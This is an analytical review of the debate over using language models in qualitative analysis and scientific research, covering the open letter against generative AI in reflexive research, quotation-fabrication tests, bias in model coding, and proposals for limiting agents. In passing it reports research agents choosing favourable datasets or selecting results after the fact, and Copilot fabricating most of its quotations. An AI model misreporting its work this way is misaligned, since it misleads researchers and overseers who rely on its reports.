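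On this view, two researchers can code a passage differently without either making a mistake, and no code is simply accurate. Jowsey, Stapleton and colleagues (2025), in *Frankenstein, thematic analysis and generative artificial intelligence*, write that qualitative researchers aim for trustworthiness rather than perfect replicability, and achieve it largely by being open about how they worked. Researchers disagree about how to show trustworthiness. Many medical journals expect authors to complete the COREQ checklist, but Braun and Clarke think such checklists push researchers towards small q work, and in 2024 they published their own guidelines.

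If reliability means producing correct results at a known, high rate, then a reflexive analysis can't be reliable, whether a person or a model does it. Critics of using models for this work therefore need an objection other than unreliability. An analysis can still contain plain errors, such as a quotation nobody said or a view attributed to twelve people when only two expressed it.

### The open letter

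The best-known objection is an open letter by Jowsey, Braun and colleagues (2025), *We Reject the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Reflexive Qualitative Research*. Its five authors include Clarke and Fine, and 419 experienced qualitative researchers from 32 countries signed it. *Currently reading Jowsey et al. (2025)* (Glessmer, 2026) summarises the letter's claims that generative AI cannot make meaning, that people should do qualitative research themselves, and that the technology does too much harm to the environment and to the workers who filter out toxic content.

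The claim that models cannot make meaning could be about conscious or functional understanding. The signatories call generative AI "simulated intelligence" that predicts text without understanding the world or the meaning of language. If they mean that it lacks conscious understanding, no improvement in its output could prove them wrong, just as perfect answers don't show that the man in Searle's Chinese room understands Chinese. They might instead mean that models lack functional understanding and can't pick up an unstated meaning, such as the worry behind a joke. Better performance could disprove that claim. Jowsey, Stapleton and colleagues make a testable claim of this kind when they write that generative AI is confined to surface-level coding.

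Better model performance can't answer the claim that reflexive research should stay human. A restaurant review by someone who had never eaten there might be right about every dish, but its readers would still feel cheated. Similarly, readers of a reflexive study may want to know how a particular person, whose background they know, came to understand the people in it. A model's output can't give them that, however good it is. The letter's central argument is that reflexive methods require a "subjective, positioned, and reflexive researcher", so using a model is inconsistent with the method even if the themes turn out well.

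The argument is a much weaker reason to keep models out of small q research, which doesn't depend on the researcher's position in the same way. De Paoli (2025) points out in *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?* that the signatories nevertheless claim that qualitative research in general "should remain a distinctly human practice".

The signatories accept that their objection about social and environmental harms is more ethical than methodological, though they consider the two connected. Braun has written that most generative AI is trained on "stolen materials" for the benefit of people who are already very rich. More accurate coding would address these criticisms only indirectly, by giving researchers larger benefits to weigh against the harms. A small model run on the researcher's own computer and trained on text whose owners had agreed to its use would address much of the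 criticism directly, even if it coded no better than current models.

Teixeira, Tschopp and Jobin (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Qualitative Research Methods*, reach a similar conclusion by weighing risks against benefits. One of their concerns is that nobody can fully explain how a model arrived at a theme. De Paoli replies that people trust many things whose workings they can't see, such as aeroplanes. But aeroplanes have a safety record, and a comparable record for interview analysis would require some agreement on what counts as a failure.

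### Copilot's quotations

Jowsey, Stapleton and colleagues tested how well a model could carry out thematic analysis. They looked for health studies from before 2022 with both a published thematic analysis and published data behind it, and found five. In September 2024 they gave each dataset to Microsoft Copilot, a general-purpose chatbot. In a single prompt, they told it to carry out every phase of the analysis, report four to eight themes with supporting quotations, and keep the whole summary within 800 words. They ran the prompt three times on each dataset and assessed the first output. Copilot took between one and about two minutes to produce each output.

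The results looked convincing at first. The researchers then searched the data for every quotation, whole and in fragments, and did the same for the quotations in the published studies. They counted a quotation as modified if some words differed but the message was the same, and as fabricated if all or part of it didn't exist in the data. The table shows averages over the five datasets.

| Quotations | Published analyses | Copilot |
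|---|---|---|
| Correct | 79.1% | 36.0% |
| Modified | 6.2% | 6.5% |
| Fabricated | 14.8% | 57.5% |

The 14.8% figure probably overstates how often people invent quotations. One study drew on 54 interviews, but the researchers had deposited only 15, so some of the missing quotations may come from the other 39. Another study's dataset seemed complete but lacked some of the quotations, and the researchers didn't reply when asked about them.

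Most of Copilot's outputs were worse than its average suggests. The published means imply that it produced 58 quotations, of which 33 were fabricated. All 14 from the incomplete dataset were correct, so it fabricated 33 of the 44 from the other four datasets, or three-quarters. One invented quotation describes immigration of health workers as something that "is identified as an existential issue". People don't talk like that in interviews, and it reads as though Copilot had put quotation marks around its own summary.

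Copilot also took most of its themes and quotations from the first two or three pages of material that sometimes ran to more than 150. Its themes overlapped little with the published ones, but the comparison was partly unfair because in two of the five studies the original researchers had examined how social and cultural context shapes people's language, which the prompt didn't ask for. The overlap was reasonable in the three studies that used ordinary thematic analysis. One of these, on a health programme for adolescents in India, had five published themes, and three of Copilot's five were similar.

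Copilot produced one of its worst results on interviews from a study by Dunn and colleagues of parenting by people with traits of borderline personality disorder, a condition that involves intense emotions and unstable relationships. Dunn and colleagues interviewed 12 parents and 21 practitioners who work with such parents, but Copilot's eight themes concerned only the parents. According to De Paoli, Copilot fabricated seven of its eight quotations and modified the other, whereas Dunn and colleagues quoted 57 passages word for word and modified three. The counts for single datasets appear to come from supplementary tables that Jowsey, Stapleton and colleagues replaced in a *Correction* (2025), and De Paoli doesn't say which version he used.

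### The same interviews, one at a time

De Paoli thinks these results reflect a poor experiment. Copilot received a whole dataset and had to do every phase at once, with no chance to improve on its first attempt. Jowsey and colleagues themselves acknowledge that better prompting might have helped. The 800-word limit can't have helped either, since it left 100 words for each of the eight themes, including quotations.

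In December 2025 De Paoli reanalysed the Dunn interviews with GPT-4o, using a procedure he had developed in earlier work:

1. The model read one interview at a time and listed codes, each with a short name, a description and a quotation.
2. It compared the codes from pairs of interviews and merged those with the same meaning. It repeated this with the merged lists until only one list was left.
3. It read the study's research question and grouped the remaining codes into themes.

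| Interviews | Codes | Codes after merging | Themes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents | 146 | 52 | 8 |
| Practitioners | 115 | 49 | 6 |
| Both together | 273 | 84 | 10 |

The separate analyses produced 261 codes in total, 12 fewer than the combined one. If the model read the same interviews individually both times, it coded them slightly differently, even with its temperature set to 0. A small q researcher would want to know why, but a reflexive researcher might not mind, since people also see new things on a second reading.

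GPT-4o didn't always follow its instructions. De Paoli asked it for 14 sub-themes in the combined analysis, but his table lists 16. He also told it to put each sub-theme under only one theme, but "Barriers to Effective Parenting" appears under two. It is the only sub-theme in one of them, "Overcoming Barriers to Parenting". A person reviewing the themes, as Braun and Clarke's fourth phase requires, would probably have merged the two themes.

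Still, the procedure produced themes for practitioners as well as parents, which Copilot had failed to do. De Paoli then compared the themes from the two analyses with the 11 published themes and found counterparts for nine of them.

| Published theme | Whose interviews | GPT-4o theme that De Paoli matched to it |
|---|---|---|
| Normalising parenting | Practitioners | Normalization of Parenting Struggles |
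| Unsupported parenting | Both | Support Systems and Community (parents), Professional Support Challenges (practitioners) |
| Lack of insight | Practitioners | Professional Support Challenges |
| Impact of trauma | Both | None |
| Connection through shared understanding | Both | None |

The combined analysis did include a theme about trauma, which would raise the count to ten.

### How much the resemblance shows

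De Paoli matched the themes himself, using their names and some of their descriptions. He calls this preliminary and notes that the Copilot study compared themes in a similar way. But some of his matches are generous. GPT-4o described "Professional Support Challenges" as covering practitioners' difficulty in balancing professionalism with care, working with other agencies and dealing with entrenched beliefs. De Paoli matches this theme to one about a lack of insight, but only the difficulty with entrenched beliefs has much to do with that. He also matches it to "Unsupported parenting", and themes this broad will match almost anything.

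De Paoli presents his approach as a descendant of Alan Turing's test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine's answers from a person's. He wants to know whether a person and a model working together can produce an analysis close enough to a human analyst's. But unlike Turing's judge, De Paoli ran the model himself and knew which themes came from it when he judged the result. A stricter version would give experts several analyses of the same interviews, some by people alone and some made with a model, without telling them which were which.

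Several human analyses would be necessary to interpret GPT-4o's match on nine of the 11 themes. *Advancing AI-driven thematic analysis in qualitative research* notes that thematic analyses vary considerably from one researcher to another. If a second human team would have matched only six themes, then nine is more agreement than one should expect from a good independent analysis. If it would have matched all 11, GPT-4o did worse than people.

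GPT-4o might have guessed some of the themes from the topic alone, since anyone who knew that a study concerned parents with mental health problems would expect themes about emotions, stigma, coping and support. As a baseline, De Paoli could have asked the model for themes without showing it any interviews, then matched those to the published ones. GPT-4o may also have seen the published article, from 2020, in its training. Dunn and colleagues wanted to learn how parents' experience differs from practitioners' view of it. In their article, a lack of insight is a theme only for practitioners, and a negative view of oneself as a parent is a theme only for parents. A reader would learn more from these differences than from the fact that both groups talked about emotions, but a count of matching themes gives the differences no extra weight.

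De Paoli concludes that the Copilot test can't justify rejecting language models altogether, and his results support that. He doesn't claim that his procedure did better than Dunn and colleagues.

### Checking quotations

The clearest improvement was in the quotations. De Paoli checked a sample of 21 of the model's 273 quotations and found them all in the interviews, though four had words missing. In one, a practitioner said that the clinic wants parents to attend group therapy "but there's never any childcare", mentioned school holidays, and then called this a basic thing that "we need to be able to provide". GPT-4o joined the two quoted parts and left out everything between them. De Paoli treats this as normal tightening of a quotation, and Dunn and colleagues had also altered the passage slightly. By the standards of the Copilot study, the four would count as modified and the other 17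 as correct.

If the 21 quotations were a random sample, finding no fabrications among them is compatible with a true fabrication rate of up to about 13%. De Paoli didn't need to sample, because a program can search the transcripts for all 273 quotations in seconds and reject any that aren't there. Like a proof checker, the program works regardless of how the model found a quotation or whether it understood it. Fabricated quotations are a serious fault in a careless analysis, but they are easy to prevent.

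De Paoli changed both the model and the procedure, so his results don't show which change made the difference. Neither of the systems he used is current.

A search can't show whether a quotation means what the analyst says it means. If a mother says, "I was a bad mother, or so they kept telling me," the quotation "I was a bad mother" would pass the check but reverse her point. De Paoli also found that about 20 of the roughly 60 quotations in the published article were among the model's, so GPT-4o and the original researchers sometimes selected the same passages. This overlap is less impressive if the model's 273 quotations cover much of the transcripts, since a longer selection would include more of the published ones by chance.

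### Replies to the letter

Most published replies accept much of what the signatories say about meaning and reflexivity, but deny that it justifies a complete ban. Friese, Nguyen-Trung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Positions*, compare generative AI to the software that qualitative researchers already use to organise their codes. They consider it a legitimate aid as long as the researcher keeps close control. Greenhalgh (2026), in *Reflexive Qualitative Research and Generative AI*, thinks the debate should be about who has authority over the interpretation, and distinguishes analysis led by AI from analysis led by people. *Why We Should Reject to Reject the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also opposes a complete ban.

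Ibrahim, Nelson and Voyer, in *Should Generative AI be Used in Reflexive Qualitative Research?*, object that generative AI isn't one method. A researcher can use a commercial chatbot whose training is secret, or an open model whose training data anyone can inspect. They think a model can be useful here whether or not it understands language as people do. Qualitative researchers care about meaning in context, and a model represents a word differently depending on the words around it, such as "state" in "nation state" and "static state". They also think researchers should be reflexive about the tool. A researcher should assume that a model is biased, find out what it tends to emphasise or leave out, and record how the prompts changed. She should also analyse some interviews herself and compare her reading with the model's.

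Goh (2026), in *Qualitative researchers' AI rejection is based on identity, not reason*, argues that a model can make researchers more reflexive. Goh runs a company that makes AI software for qualitative research, so he has an interest in the outcome. His best example is a study of 371 transcripts of schoolchildren's group discussions, in which an AI system agreed with expert analysts 96% of the time about the children's reasoning. In one disagreement, the system accepted as evidence a child's personal anecdote that the analysts had dismissed, and they had to reconsider what counts as reasoning. A model used in this way doesn't need to understand anything or even be right most of the time, because the researchers decide whether its suggestions have merit. But one example doesn't show how often such suggestions help or waste the researchers' time.

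These replies are effective against the claim that models have no place in any phase of reflexive research. If a researcher reads the transcripts, considers a model's suggestions and takes responsibility for the interpretation, the study still has the positioned, reflexive researcher that the signatories require. The signatories would have to explain why a suggestion from a model is worse than one from a colleague. One possible reason is that a colleague can say where a suggestion comes from. Another is that a list of plausible codes may influence how a researcher reads the interviews before she has formed her own view, which would be a reason to do the initial coding alone.

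The replies don't refute the claim that people should do the interpreting. De Paoli comes closest to trying when he calls it a category mistake to reject an analysis that meets accepted standards just because interpretation is supposed to be human. But reflexive researchers count a human interpreter among those standards, so his argument works only against people who already judge an analysis by its results.

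De Paoli reports that Deborah Lupton, who co-wrote the letter, responded to comments online by asking whether AI worship was the new religion. She and her co-authors don't seem to have published a formal answer. Jowsey discussed the letter in Nature's *Meet the academics refusing to use generative AI* (2026), which describes these academics as sick of arguing about the subject.

### Errors that depend on who is speaking

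The case for using a model is strongest when there are too many interviews for people to read closely. According to Cotter and colleagues, Anthropic announced in March 2026 that its AI interviewer had collected answers from nearly 81,000 people in 159 countries and 70 languages. They object that a model has no identity or life history from which to approach these people, and that it still isn't neutral, because its training text carries the stereotypes and dominant views of its time.

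An earlier study, *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias* (Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao, 2023), gives some evidence of what can go wrong. It used 2,407 interviews with parents in Cox's Bazar, Bangladesh, about their hopes for their eldest child. Some of the parents were Rohingya refugees and others were local residents. Sociologists read a subset of the interviews closely and developed a set of codes, of which the study used 19. The codes distinguished ambitions, which are concrete, such as wanting a child to become a doctor, from aspirations, which concern values, such as wanting a child to live with dignity. The sociologists then coded 789 of the interviews by hand.

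ChatGPT (running GPT-3.5) and two versions of Llama 2 coded the same material. For each code, the researchers gave the model detailed instructions and four worked examples, and told it to explain its interpretation before choosing a label. For comparison, they trained a small, specialised program for each code on the sociologists' work, a method they call iQual. They tested the language models and these programs on 200 interviews kept out of the training.

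| Method | Average F1 over the 19 codes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| iQual | 0.54 | 96.9% |
| ChatGPT | 0.41 | 90.9% |
| Llama 2 | 0.29 | 85.4% |
| Llama 2, chat version | 0.27 | 85.1% |

The accuracy figures look high because most codes apply to few answers, so a program could score well without applying them. F1 is more informative here, and even iQual's F1 was far from perfect.

All three language models applied most codes too often, and some codes much more than others. In the sociologists' coding, secular aspirations were about 1.2 times as common as religious ones. In ChatGPT's coding, they were about three times as common, so someone relying on ChatGPT would have thought religion mattered much less to these parents.

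Ashwin and colleagues then tested whether the errors depended on who was speaking by regressing each method's errors on the speaker's characteristics, including refugee status, sex, education, income and experience of trauma. iQual's errors were related to these characteristics for only one of the 19 codes, about what one would expect by chance at the usual 5% threshold. The language models' errors were related to them for many of the codes.

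Such errors can change a study's conclusions, as they did with labels for speeches and news reports. One code marked low ambitions for a child's education.

| Comparison | Sociologists' codes | ChatGPT's codes |
|---|---|---|
| Refugees against local residents | Refugees expressed low ambitions significantly more often | No significant difference, and the estimate has the opposite sign |
| Eldest child a boy against a girl | No significant difference | Parents of boys expressed low ambitions significantly more often |

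When iQual extended the sociologists' coding to all the interviews, the second difference became marginally significant in the opposite direction from ChatGPT's. An aid agency that used ChatGPT's codes could have missed a real difference between refugees and residents and designed a programme around a difference between boys and girls that the sociologists' codes didn't support.

Ashwin and colleagues suggest that the models had biases from their training text, which contains little about people like those interviewed. Other explanations are possible. The models worked from machine translations into English, and the refugees' interviews in Rohingya had already gone through Bengali, so translation may have distorted some people's answers more than others'. The models also coded each answer without the rest of the interview, though a remark about a child's schooling can mean something different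 after the parent has explained that the camp has no secondary school.

The models in the 2023 version are very old. The journal version, Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2025), adds Llama 3 and still finds bias, but that model is old too. The researchers suspect that the problem will persist as models improve, but this is a guess, and their recommendation depends on it. They argue that anyone checking a model for bias needs human codes, and may as well use them to train a specialised program. But human codes can also help correct a language model's estimates statistically, and with a much better model that might be more precise.

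The results count against the view that coding is reliable because the analyst understands the interviews. The iQual programs had learnt only which features of the text went with which codes, and no one would say they understood a refugee's hopes. ChatGPT could write a sensible paragraph about those hopes, but it did worse at the coding. Reliable coding still depended on the understanding of the sociologists, who had read the interviews closely enough to decide what the codes should be and where they applied.

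The test also treats the sociologists' codes as correct. If they had consistently misread the refugees, perhaps by hearing religious phrases as resignation, iQual would have learnt to do the same, and its errors would have looked unbiased. A reader could suspect this only by knowing who the sociologists were and what their relationship to the refugees was, which reflexive researchers publish.

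## How far to restrict use: proposals and rules

The open letter against generative AI concerned one family of methods. Other researchers have proposed limits for science as a whole, and some think science needs no new limits. A limit based on how often models make mistakes should loosen as models improve, but better models won't change a limit based on who can be held responsible for a result.

In *How should the advancement of large language models affect the practice of science?* (Binz, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025), four groups of scientists give their views and reply to each other. They wrote mainly in 2023 and 2024, so some of their claims about models' abilities are out of date.

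### Specialised tools instead of language models

Emily Bender, who devised the octopus argument with Koller, and her colleagues Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West form the strictest of the four groups. They hold that a language model represents how words are distributed in text, not the information that people get from reading it. They think it may be adequate for narrow linguistic tasks, such as checking grammar, transcribing speech or translating (in which they include writing code). For most other work, they expect small models built for one task and tested on it to do better and be easier to understand.

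They particularly object to literature reviews written by models. They say a model produces a claim first and then predicts which citation would usually go with such text, whereas a scholar reads a paper before making a claim based on it. The objection is weaker for an agent that searches for papers and reads them before it writes, although such an agent can still misrepresent them.

Bender, Bergstrom and West nevertheless want no new prohibitions, because they think the existing norms of science already forbid the bad uses. In their view, using a model in place of human subjects amounts to fabricating data, having a model write a first draft breaks plagiarism rules because nobody can trace the source of its wording, and a reviewer who lets a model write the review neglects a duty.

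Small programs trained on the sociologists' work coded the interviews from Bangladesh better than ChatGPT did, which gives this group some support. But otto-SR, which runs on general-purpose models, found more of the eligible studies than human reviewers did. The charge of fabrication also seems too broad, because a study fabricates nothing if it calls its simulated answers simulated and corrects them using answers from real people, as Ludwig and colleagues propose.

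### Models as translators

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *To protect science we must use LLMs as zero-shot translators*, would allow somewhat more. Scientists could use a model to convert material they supply into another form, but not as a source of facts. "Zero-shot" means that the user chooses the material and the new form, and nobody trained the model specifically for that conversion.

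Their example is a summary of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 for one, it wrote that processing personal data requires explicit consent, which is wrong because consent is only one of several legal grounds. They then gave it a list of facts adapted from the British regulator's guidance and asked for a two-paragraph summary. This time the model described consent correctly. If it had made a mistake, the user could have found it by comparing the summary with the list.

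Mittelstadt and colleagues would restrict models because nothing in the training guarantees true answers. The training text mixes facts with jokes, fiction and falsehoods, and the people who rate a model's answers can't judge claims outside their expertise. Mittelstadt and colleagues worry less about obvious inventions than about subtle mistakes in a confident tone, which can convince experts too. They think models would still be useful for many tasks, such as converting data from one laboratory instrument into the format that another needs, or expanding notes into a report.

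Mittelstadt and colleagues admit that translation isn't always safe. A model that writes code for an obscure software library may call functions that don't exist, unless the user also supplies the library's documentation. The model that wrote the dulaglutide summary was also transforming text it had been given, and it left out the dose, the comparison and the period.

The best objection to this rule is that it forbids some outputs the user can check. A model that finds a new proof is generating knowledge and so breaks the rule, even if the proof checker Lean accepts the proof. Translation is safer than answering an open question because the user can compare the output with something trustworthy. A rule that allowed any output the user can check would keep this advantage and also allow the proof.

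### Autonomy that an agent has to earn

Eulig would make an agent's freedom depend on its performance. He proposes scoring three things separately: whether the agent's result is correct, whether its explanation holds in every case the agent claims it covers, and whether the agent is honest, meaning that it states its limits and revises its conclusions when data contradict them. Each field would set its own thresholds. An agent would remain a tool unless it met all three, which would qualify it for the trust that scientists give a co-author.

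The scores have to be separate because an agent can do well on one and badly on another. In his detector experiment, some agents reported openly where their measure worked but were wrong about why.

That experiment had 28 runs on one simulated problem, which isn't enough to set the thresholds. An explanation is also hard to score unless someone knows the right one or has data that could contradict it. An agent would therefore qualify for autonomy mostly on solved problems and then work autonomously on unsolved ones, where its record may not apply. The test is also too strict for some work. An agent that explained its proofs badly would fail, even though nobody needs its explanation to trust a theorem that Lean has checked.

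*Position: The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm To Sustain Trustworthy Science* (Mo, 2026) would give agents more freedom. Mo relies on Hans Reichenbach's distinction between how scientists arrive at an idea and how they justify it. August Kekulé said he discovered the structure of benzene in a dream, but chemists judged the structure on the evidence. By the same reasoning, an agent may find ideas by any means if people can follow the evidence for its claims.

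People accept each other's explanations partly because a scientist who gives bad ones can lose a reputation or a job, but an agent has neither to lose. Mo therefore wants research software to record every prompt, output and decision automatically. Programs would check all the results for consistency. People would inspect a random sample and anything the programs flagged, and would fully review the claims with the highest stakes. A named person would be responsible for verifying each contribution an agent makes.

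There is some evidence that such records help. Luo and colleagues, whom Mo cites, studied two systems that carry out machine learning research and write it up. The systems sometimes chose favourable datasets or selected results after the fact. A reader of the finished paper could easily miss this, and Luo and colleagues needed the logs and code to detect it. A log would also have shown that each agent in the immigration study fitted 100 statistical models before reporting one.

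An agent's stated reasoning may not be how it reached its conclusion, so that part of the record deserves less trust than the list of analyses it ran. Mo also acknowledges that detailed logs cost money and can expose private data. Someone has to read them too, and Mo expects the work that needs checking to grow much faster than people's capacity to check it. The paper estimates that this gap will be 250 to 30,000 times as wide within five years. That assumes the length of tasks agents can complete will keep growing as it has recently and that verification won't improve at all, though proof checkers are already a counterexample to the second assumption.

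### Decisions to keep for people

Matthew Botvinick of Google DeepMind and Samuel Gershman of Harvard, another of the groups in the collection by Binz and colleagues, would let AI do most scientific work once it is good enough. However capable AI becomes, they would still have people decide which problems to work on, and would keep human understanding as a goal of basic science. Like Krenn and colleagues, they do not think perfect predictions are enough.

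Botvinick and Gershman think the choice of research problems depends on values as well as facts, and that these values change. Scientists no longer study homosexuality as a disorder or genetics through the lens of eugenics, and they accept more limits on animal experiments than they used to. A developer could train a model to share people's current values, but Botvinick and Gershman regard this as very different from letting the model decide how those values develop.

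Eric Schulz and his co-authors, who take the most permissive view, ask why scientists should refuse help from a model that has proved good at choosing fruitful topics. But people disagree about what counts as fruitful, and that disagreement is the reason to leave the choice to humans.

Scientists already involve models in deciding what to investigate. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), a study from OpenAI, analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT. When exploring new directions, they often asked it to propose what to investigate. When developing a specific question, they typically supplied the idea and asked for help refining or evaluating it. None of this breaks Botvinick and Gershman's rule, since the scientist still decides, but a scientist who always chooses from a model's list has given up part of the decision.

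### Principles instead of prohibitions

Marco Marelli, Adina Roskies, Balazs Aczel, Colin Allen, Dirk Wulff and Qiong Zhang prefer principles to strict regulation. They ask researchers to report which model they used and how, to publish prompts and responses where possible, and to set quality criteria before using a model. They also want researchers to consider that models mostly reflect people in rich Western countries. They oppose bans partly because they expect researchers would still use models, but in secret, which would make science less transparent. That argument would count against almost any rule that is hard to enforce, and researchers who ignored a ban could also ignore a request for disclosure.

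Schulz, Daniel Schad, Marcel Binz, Stephan Alaniz, Ven Popov and Zeynep Akata compare a language model to a knowledgeable research assistant who does excellent work but makes mistakes. Scientists already have norms for working with fallible colleagues, such as checking facts and crediting contributions, so this group sees no need for new rules. They had GPT-4 write the first draft of their contribution from their meeting notes.

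Schulz's group opposes new rules because it thinks existing norms allow most uses of language models, while Bender's group opposes them because it thinks those norms already rule out many uses. This disagreement suggests that the norms are unclear about language models, which is an argument for putting guidance in writing.

Marelli's group rejects the comparison with an assistant. A supervisor can ask an assistant for reasons, correct her and expect her to learn, but scientists often can't tell why a model makes a mistake or when it will make the next one. This is the most serious objection to the permissive view, because the usual checks on a colleague's work depend on the mistakes being of familiar kinds, and models can make unfamiliar ones.

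### Illusions of understanding

All these positions are about what a model may do. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, are more concerned about how relying on a model affects scientists. They fear a period in which science produces more but people understand less, and they describe three illusions that would keep scientists from noticing.

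The illusion of explanatory depth is believing that one understands something better than one does. Suppose an epidemiologist uses a model that predicts hospital admissions with 97% accuracy, and she comes to feel that she understands why people fall ill. The model may not capture any of the causes, just as the model of planetary orbits did not. Messeri and Crockett cite experiments in which people thought they understood a phenomenon better after merely learning that scientists understood it. In other experiments, people who had searched the internet for explanations mistook what they could look up for what they knew, and students who answered questions with AI assistance overestimated their own knowledge.

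The illusion of exploratory breadth affects whole fields. Scientists believe they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those their tools can test. Similarly, when online studies became popular in social science, researchers used more questionnaires and fewer measures of behaviour, because questionnaires are easier to put online. Messeri and Crockett compare such narrowing to planting a single crop, which is efficient but vulnerable to disease.

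An AI tool's output reflects the views of its developers and the text it was trained on. The illusion of objectivity is the belief that the output reflects no point of view, or that it can represent everyone's. An editor might use a model to judge manuscripts because it seems free of favouritism, and not notice that it consistently rates one kind of work more highly.

Much of this argument holds even if models are accurate. A scientist can mistake a model's understanding for her own even when all its answers are correct, and a field can neglect questions that a perfectly accurate tool isn't suited to. Messeri and Crockett think that better models may make these problems worse, because people will trust the models more. The illusion of objectivity is a partial exception. If a model could reproduce the views of every group, a researcher who believed this would be right.

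Someone could accept this argument and still trust every result a model produces. Messeri and Crockett don't want to ban AI from research. They think the risk is low when a scientist uses it for routine tasks, or to write code she could have written herself, and they recommend working in teams whose members differ in training and background. But individual care doesn't stop a field from narrowing. If researchers who use AI publish faster, the kinds of question they ask will crowd out others, however competently each of them works.

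In *The Industrialization of Research*, Jeannot (2026) adds a longer-term worry that also applies to accurate models. If an agent can do in hours what takes a doctoral student three years, an institution may sensibly decide to train fewer students. Output would rise at first, but decades later too few people might have the expertise to tell when the agents were wrong. Jeannot also compares future theories to a chess program's moves, which grandmasters cannot always explain but trust because the program wins. However, people can do more than accept a result. Botvinick and Gershman point out that scientists already use AlphaFold's predictions to advance basic science.

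### Evidence on checking and narrowing

Messeri and Crockett's experiments on false confidence mostly involved internet users and students, and little direct evidence exists yet about scientists. More evidence exists on whether science now produces ideas faster than people can test them. For *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Google, Google DeepMind, MIT and elsewhere analysed 15 million conversations with Gemini and surveyed more than 600 scientists. The scientists said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, which they mostly spent on more research. They also reported a larger backlog of untested hypotheses and a substantial need to verify AI's output. Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026) reports that this checking uses up part of the time saved.

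Developing hypotheses faster doesn't speed up science equally, because they still have to be tested. Suppose a hypothesis takes 10 hours to develop and 40 to test. If AI cuts development to 1 hour, the total falls from 50 hours to 41, a saving of 18%. If the scientist spends the saved time developing more hypotheses, the backlog of untested ones grows. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, says the biggest question for policymakers and funders is how to validate the coming wave of AI-generated ideas.

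A backlog gives scientists a reason to check less carefully, though it doesn't show that they understand less. Liao and colleagues found that scientists followed up on ChatGPT's output after about a third of their requests, for example by asking it to clarify, check or revise an answer. They did so more often when the task required more expertise. These figures understate how much scientists check, because they leave out checks made elsewhere, such as in a textbook.

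The evidence on narrowing is mixed. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) invited authors from 121,640 preprints to evaluate hypotheses that models had generated from puzzles in the authors' own papers. In all, 6,749 scientists took part, roughly one for every 18 preprints, so they may not be typical. They rated how novel, feasible and likely to be true each hypothesis was, and said whether they were willing to pursue it.

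The preprints came from biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, and the models' hypotheses scored lowest in social science. Bao and colleagues think this is probably because models do worse in fields with many competing approaches. That would fit the difference between checkable calculations and the interpretation of interviews, but ratings alone can't show whether the hypotheses were worse or researchers in that field rated more harshly. Senior scientists were less willing than junior ones to pursue a model's hypothesis, regardless of how highly they rated it.

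The results partly contradict Messeri and Crockett's fears about the variety of ideas. Models without extended reasoning tended to propose similar hypotheses, but those from reasoning models were as varied as the human authors' hypotheses. The scientists themselves favoured probable, familiar hypotheses over novel ones, so models aren't the only possible cause of a narrower range of ideas.

However, every model proposed far fewer null hypotheses than people did, such as that a drug makes no difference to sleep. Bao and colleagues studied 39 million papers from 2010 to 2025 and found that, after the release of ChatGPT, the share without any null statement rose and the range of the literature narrowed. The timing fits the idea that models are narrowing science, but many other things changed in those years.

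*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026), by contrast, found that models' ideas covered a much narrower range of types than those in published papers, and that too many combined or synthesised existing work. The study gave models the related work that had preceded each paper and compared their ideas with what the paper had done. The results held across model families and fields. These results and the previous finding could both be right, because a hundred hypotheses can differ in content and still all be proposals to combine two known methods.

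Bao and colleagues also found evidence against treating a model as a neutral judge. When they had models rate the hypotheses, the scores clustered in the upper middle of the scale, and the models strongly favoured model-written hypotheses on novelty. A small model trained on the scientists' ratings did much better, and agreed with experts more closely than reviewers agreed with each other. But a model trained to predict scientists' preferences will also reproduce their preference for familiar ideas.

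### Closed models

Another argument for restriction concerns access. People can use a closed model only by sending it text and reading the reply, while anyone can download and run an open-weight model. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) argue that closed models undermine scientific conclusions in three ways.

A company can update a model without notice or withdraw it, and then nobody can repeat the experiments that used it. Schulz's group could not reproduce their own results while revising a paper, probably because the provider had altered the model.

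The product may also contain more than a language model, such as hidden instructions, filters or a web search. If it does well on an arithmetic test, a researcher can't tell whether the model can calculate or the company has attached a calculator.

Finally, the company behind a fully closed model withholds the probabilities that the model assigns to its possible outputs. A doctor who asks for a diagnosis needs to know how confident the model is, and most methods of estimating this use those probabilities. The doctor can ask the model to state its confidence, but the number it writes may not match them.

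These problems matter most when the conclusion is about the model itself. Michaelov and colleagues accept the use of closed models to show that something is possible and to produce solutions that someone can verify. A proof checked in Lean still holds after the company retires the model that found it. Labelling speeches falls in between, because an estimate corrected with a validation sample still holds after the model is retired, but the model's accuracy figure doesn't apply to its replacement.

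Even with open weights, results can vary with the hardware and software, and explaining why a model behaves as it does may require its training data. Requiring open models would also reduce accuracy wherever a closed model performs better. Michaelov and colleagues therefore treat the choice between open and closed models as a decision about method that researchers should justify. They know of almost no research venues with a policy on this choice. One exception is ACL Rolling Review, which handles papers on language processing and advises reviewers not to ask authors for comparisons with closed models.

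### Rules from journals, funders and review bodies

The rules that institutions have adopted are closer to Marelli's principles than to any of the stricter proposals. In 2025 four organisations that set standards for systematic reviews (Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence) issued a joint position statement. The European Commission first issued its non-binding "living" guidelines on generative AI in research in 2024 and revised them in 2025. Journals and funders have their own policies. All these institutions revise their documents, so the dates in the table matter.

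| Source | Permits | Requires | Forbids or discourages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint statement on evidence synthesis (2025) | AI in a review, if the authors can show that it won't compromise rigour or integrity | Human oversight, and a full report of any AI that makes or suggests judgements | Uses that the authors can't justify in this way |
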